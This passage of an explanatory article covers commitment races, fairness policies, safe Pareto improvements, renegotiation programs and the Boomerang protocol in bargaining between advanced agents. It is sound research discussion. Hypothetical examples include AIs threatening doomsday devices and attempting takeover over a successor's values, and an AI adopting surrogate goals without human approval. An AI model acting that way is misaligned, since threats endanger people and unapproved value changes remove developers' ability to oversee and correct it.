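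The policy is a good answer to the race because a player who commits to demanding $6 before Yudkowsky has thought about the game has the same chance of being accepted as one who commits afterwards. The policy also costs less than refusing every unfair demand. When the other player demands $6, someone who always gives in gets $4, someone who always refuses gets nothing, and someone who follows Yudkowsky's policy gets about $3.33 on average.

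In Chicken, suppose a driver thinks a payoff of 3 each is fair and sees that the other driver will go straight. If it swerves with probability p, the other driver's expected payoff is 4p − 10(1 − p), which is below 3 whenever p is below 13/14. So it needs to go straight only slightly more than one time in fourteen to keep the other driver below the fair payoff. This lowers its own average payoff from 1, which it would get by always swerving, to about 0.2, because a crash gives it −10.

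Yudkowsky described a more general principle in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent can accept a bargain it considers unfair as long as both sides do worse than they would under the bargain it considers fair. The other side then has no reason to misrepresent its standard of fairness. One commenter turned this into a rule that gives each player what the other thinks it deserves. In the example with two standards of fairness, the first player would get 5 and the second 3.33. They would lose 1.67 units between them instead of all 10, and neither could gain by demanding more.

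Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky's reasoning but replied that it is not consequentialist in his narrow sense. Once the other player is irrevocably committed to demanding $6, giving in guarantees $4, so an agent that looks only at the consequences from then on will always give in. Kokotajlo worries that early AI systems may reason this way, because people build them to or because they pick up textbook ideas about rationality, and that they may already be in a commitment race by the time they can adopt a better policy.

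### Whether the other side would respond as intended

Yudkowsky's policy changes what the other player can gain, so it helps only if the other player responds to that incentive. Another commenter pointed out that the other player could use the same method. Suppose it believes it deserves $6 and you deserve $4. It could accept your demand for $5 with a probability slightly below 4/5, so that you expect less than $4 and gain nothing by insisting on an equal split. Each player is then trying to make the other give up its standard of fairness.

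Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not try to win by being more sophisticated than each other. They would choose policies that give their opponents no reason to try, and would refuse to reward anyone who tried anyway. The commenter answered that this is itself a standard of fairness, though a more abstract one, and asked why most superintelligent agents would share it. An agent that starts out believing most others will predict its behavior and adapt to it has good reason to be stubborn. Whether it ever abandons that belief may depend on its early commitments.

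A reply to *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post defending Yudkowsky's approach, describes the same symmetry between threateners and their targets. Each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other has to adapt. A commenter on the 2025 post on superintelligence defended refusal by arguing that it punishes the earlier decision to become an unyielding agent. Refusal deters that decision only if whoever makes it can foresee the refusal.

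When deterrence fails, refusing to give in can do great harm. In an example the philosopher Derek Parfit gave in 1984, two people share an island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow it up. The victim gains freedom by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then the enslaver briefly forgets this change and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to become someone who ignores threats, but still irrational to refuse this one.

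Kokotajlo similarly distinguishes exploitation from harm. Nobody can profit from threatening an agent that never gives in, but some agents may carry out their threats anyway because they committed to them earlier. If enough agents do this, resisting exploitation may do the resisting agent more harm than it prevents.

Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, doubted that Yudkowsky's method generalizes. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. The solution might simply be for everyone to race as cleverly as possible, or to combine racing with trade and cooperation.

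*Cooperative Oracles* is one attempt to formalize and generalize Yudkowsky's idea. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. This makes it possible to study bargaining between players with different standards of fairness, but the model takes those standards as given, so agents would still have to choose them.

Yudkowsky conceded to Dai that there is "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He had meant to describe properties that a solution would need, and did not claim to have derived a solution from first principles. An agent can use his policy to remove the reward for making an excessive demand first, but agents may still disagree about which demands are excessive.

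### Kokotajlo's guarded optimism

Kokotajlo still expects most advanced agents to handle these problems better than humans do. One reason is that bullying is worthwhile only if most potential victims give in. An agent that expects to meet many others with defenses against exploitation has much less to gain from aggressive commitments, which would waste resources and might lead the others to unite against it. He also doubts that many agents will start out as pure consequentialists. Evolution, culture or training will usually have given them some resistance to exploitation, and an agent that understands commitment races has a reason to keep it.

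Kokotajlo also suggests looking beyond simple decision rules. An agent could try to recognize when others are exploiting it and refuse to go along, and keep refining its understanding of exploitation. It could also learn from human societies, which have long experience with oaths and standards of fairness that people with different interests can accept. He notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it.

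Dai was less reassured by the human record because people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and governments frequently negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them might inherit these weaknesses. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen and considered the risk unacceptably high, although he thought AI systems would most likely argue, occasionally fight and eventually establish stable norms.

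He also proposed that an agent could gain time by committing early to keep learning about the world and about bargaining, but to avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might demand until it has found a good bargaining strategy. This commitment doesn't lock the agent into a particular demand, but it works only if the agent makes it before learning too much about the others.

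## The view that conditional commitments can limit the cost of a clash

Two agents that can't agree on a fair division may still both want their disagreement to do less damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would normally go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the damage of fighting, and neither would have to drop its claim or accept the other's idea of fairness.

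Such a lottery is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. This guarantee matters because agents often disagree about what would happen without the change. In Chicken, each driver may expect to go straight while the other swerves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that neither driver will then agree to let a coin decide who goes straight. With the payoffs used earlier, the coin toss is worth 2.5 to each driver, but each expects 4 without it. Even a driver who privately expects less has a reason to claim to expect 4. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it leaves neither driver worse off, whichever of them is right.

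### Leaving the decision to representatives

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with an example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a representative decide whether to demand the desert or refrain. Each representative will raise an army either way, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. The table shows the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

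| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both countries can avoid a war by telling their representatives not to raise an army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country really gets 1 instead of −3.

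The countries don't need to know how likely a clash is. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the representatives never choose an action if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. If each representative demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

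This works because the representatives act on the numbers in their instructions. Agents that act for themselves would notice that a clash had become less harmful, and might demand more. Improving the other outcomes as well could preserve the game's structure, but a theorem by Sauerberg and Oesterheld rules this out for ordinary Chicken, even if the drivers can commit to destroying part of their own payoffs. When at least one driver swerves, no change can help one driver without hurting the other, so those outcomes must stay as they are. The game then keeps its structure only if a crash is still worth −10 to each driver.

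### How a renegotiation program works

DiGiovanni and colleagues change only what happens after a clash. Their agents submit renegotiation programs, each of which contains an original program and a proposal for replacing bad outcomes:

```
IF the other program is also a renegotiation program THEN
    find the outcome of the two original programs
    IF both programs propose the same improvement on it
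    THEN play my part in the improved outcome
    ELSE play my part in the original outcome
ELSE do what my original program does
```

The first line checks whether the counterpart is willing to renegotiate. If it isn't, the last line applies, and the program acts as it would have without the extra clause. If the counterpart is willing, the second line works out what the two original programs would do against each other, so the original demands stay in force. The third line matters when those demands clash. It compares the two proposals, each of which must leave both agents at least as well off as the clash would. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out, and if they don't, the clash goes ahead.

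The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. The first AI's original program demands a 50 percent share for its own values, no matter what. The second demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if the first refuses. These demands total 130 percent, so the device goes off.

In the renegotiation versions, the AIs still demand 50 and 80 percent. But if the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, each proposes that both AIs attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The AIs still fight and still disagree about who deserves what, but both prefer this fight to the original outcome.

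Clashes of this kind can happen even when every agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time, but each side prefers a different slot. Each assistant's owner thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its owner's favorite slot but gives way to a program that never yields. Both owners therefore submit programs that never yield, and the meeting doesn't take place. With renegotiation programs, they could fall back on a third slot that neither side likes much but both prefer to no meeting.

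An agent loses nothing by adding a renegotiation clause, as long as others don't treat it worse for doing so. If the agents' proposals match, it gets an outcome at least as good as the one it would have got without the clause, and otherwise it gets that same outcome.

### A fallback for Chicken

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a stronger result. Under certain assumptions, agents have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each agent at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome of the game. This means that no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded fully to the other's demands.

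In Chicken, a driver who concedes fully gets 1. Suppose both drivers insist on 4, so that their original programs would crash at −10 each. They could fall back on a lottery in which both swerve with probability 11/13 and crash with probability 2/13. Each driver's expected payoff is then

(11 × 3 − 2 × 10) / 13 = 1.

This fallback meets the paper's definition of an improvement, since 1 is better than −10 for both drivers, and it gives each driver exactly the guaranteed minimum. The programs need a shared random draw for this lottery, which the model can accommodate. If each driver could commit to destroying something worth 2 to them, both could swerve and reach the same payoffs with no risk of a crash.

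The fallback keeps some of the damage, even though both drivers could swerve and get 3, so that a driver who would otherwise have given in has no reason to cause a clash. Suppose driver 1 insists on 4 and driver 2 would have given in. If a clash led to 3 each, driver 2 would do better to insist on 4 as well and get 3 instead of 1. Driver 1 would then get 3 instead of 4, and would regret having offered the fallback. If a clash is worth only 1, driver 2 gains nothing by refusing the demand.

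However, this reasoning applies to a driver who knows that the other will insist. A driver who thinks the other might give in has more reason to insist when a clash does less harm. Let q be the probability that the other driver insists on 4, and suppose it otherwise swerves. Without the fallback, insisting is better than swerving only when q is below 1/12, as in the earlier calculation for a blind commitment. With the fallback, the expected payoff is 4 − 3q for insisting and 3 − 2q for swerving, so insisting is better whenever q is below 1. If both drivers insisted for this reason, each would get 1, which is better than a crash but worse than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

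The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to join a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage others to demand more. One possible condition is that an agent's demand doesn't depend on whether its counterpart participates. DiGiovanni and colleagues' model meets this condition because the agents choose their programs independently.

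A stricter condition requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't participate. For example, an agent might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most counterparts to participate, but only 50 percent if it knew that this one wouldn't. It would meet the first condition but not the stricter one. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

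### Offering several improvements at once

Renegotiation also seems to bring back the equilibrium selection problem, because the agents have to propose the same improvement. Driver 1 might propose replacing a crash with payoffs of 4 for itself and 1 for driver 2, while driver 2 proposes the reverse. The proposals wouldn't match, so the drivers would still crash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program offer a set of improvements. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. In Chicken, driver 1 can offer every outcome that gives driver 2 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 4. Driver 2 can do the same with the roles reversed. The sets then overlap only where each driver gets 1, so the programs choose that outcome. Driver 1 keeps its chance of a better result, because if driver 2 turns out to accept 4 for driver 1 and 1 for itself,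 the programs choose that instead.

The agents have to use the same rule for picking an outcome, but they have little reason to fight over which rule to use. They can adjust their sets to reach the same result under any rule, so choosing one is similar to choosing a common programming language.

Sometimes an agent's offer should also depend on what the other would accept. Suppose the drivers would otherwise replace a crash with an outcome worth 2 to driver 1 and 0 to driver 2. If driver 1 added an outcome worth 1 to each driver to its set, the rule might pick that instead, leaving driver 1 worse off. Driver 1 can avoid this by adding only outcomes that raise driver 2's payoff to 1 and keep its own at 2 or more. Each program therefore takes into account how the other makes offers.

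Sets don't completely solve the selection problem. If driver 1 thinks driver 2 will probably accept driver 1's favorite outcome, driver 1 has no reason to offer driver 2 a payoff above 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can therefore fail to improve on the guaranteed minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

### What the agents must believe and be able to check

The guarantee depends on three assumptions that the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to relax or understand better.

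The first assumption is that agents commit independently. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that each agent must either believe that its choice reveals almost nothing about the others' choices, or ignore what it reveals. In a commitment race, an agent may instead announce its commitment early to influence the others. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says it still needs to check this more carefully.

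The second assumption is that agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. An agent can withhold its fallback from any counterpart that bargains harder because of it, which would seem to remove the reason to bargain harder. But agents may worry that studying every detail of a counterpart's program would let others exploit them, so they may check only whether it renegotiates at all. An agent that refuses to renegotiate could then demand more of every agent that is willing to. Macé and colleagues originally called their assumptions about beliefs mild, but a July 2026 update to their article calls them "arguably strong".

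The algorithm behind the guarantee also has a flaw, which the Center on Long-Term Risk credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. It offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same general kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive in response. In Chicken, suppose driver 2 could settle for 3 after a clash but considers holding out for 4. Driver 2 would need to be more than 93 percent sure of success if failure meant a crash, but only 67 percent sure if failure meant a fallback worth 1. The obvious fix is to withdraw the fallback from counterparts that respond this way, but the researchers have not yet confirmed that the proof would still work.

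The third assumption is that agents can verify what a counterpart's program would have done in other circumstances. Otherwise, driver 1 can't tell whether driver 2 would have insisted on 4 anyway or is insisting only because driver 1 offers a fallback. Partial transparency may not be enough, since a driver could hide the difference in the part of its program that the other can't inspect.

Some safe Pareto improvements don't require players to read each other's code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a certain action.

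### How an early commitment can rule out renegotiation

An agent can add a renegotiation clause without first working out what to demand, which makes the approach attractive in a commitment race. However, the agent has to add the clause before it makes an irreversible commitment. For example, a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel can't take part in a lottery that requires them to swerve.

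The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that crude early commitments could prevent this. Its example involves surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something it didn't originally value, and gives in to threats against that goal as readily as to threats against its original goals. If the surrogate goal is slightly easier to threaten, a threatener will target it instead, and any threat it carries out will do less harm.

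Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, no one could approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could never adopt one. Developers could prevent this by adding an exception that allows surrogate goals when no human is available to ask.

Surrogate goals may also work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first could set them too high because it expects threats to target something it doesn't yet care about. If this is right, agents still have a reason to rush to commit, but the commitment would be one that makes conflict less harmful.

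### Delaying when commitments become binding

The Boomerang protocol deals with the problem that two agents may both commit before either learns what the other has done. Instead of making a clash cheaper, it gives agents time to notice the clash and withdraw. It has three basic rules:

- Every commitment remains tentative for a fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
- Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
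- An agent's decision can depend on another agent's final decision only if the other agent's period ends first.

Suppose driver 1 throws out its steering wheel one second into a game of Chicken. Driver 2 doesn't see this and throws out its own a second later. If the tentative period lasts a minute, driver 1's commitment becomes final a second before driver 2's. Driver 2 can therefore submit "withdraw if driver 1 doesn't", while driver 1 keeps its commitment. Driver 1 then goes straight and gets 4, and driver 2 swerves and gets 1. Driver 2 could decide to go straight regardless, but it can't reveal this in time to frighten driver 1 into swerving.

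Another rule lets the second driver offer a better deal, such as paying the first a small sum if both stop. The first driver can then make its decision depend on whether the second goes through with the deal.

In Chicken, the protocol avoids a wasteful fallback that gives each agent a payoff of 1, but it rewards whoever commits first. The agents still race to publish a commitment, though they no longer crash just because one learned of the other's commitment too late.

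The protocol also needs an institution to enforce the delay, such as a blockchain network or a powerful international body. This institution has to record when each agent committed, reject commitments that break the rules, and make outside commitments less convenient or less credible than its own. A critic objected that the first driver would rather make an irrevocable commitment somewhere else. A defender replied that the first driver gives up nothing by using the protocol, because its commitment becomes final before the second driver's. But a driver that expects to be second does give something up, so it has a reason to commit outside the system. The protocol also can't yet prevent an agent from announcing its decision publicly and paying a trusted intermediary to submit it under seal.
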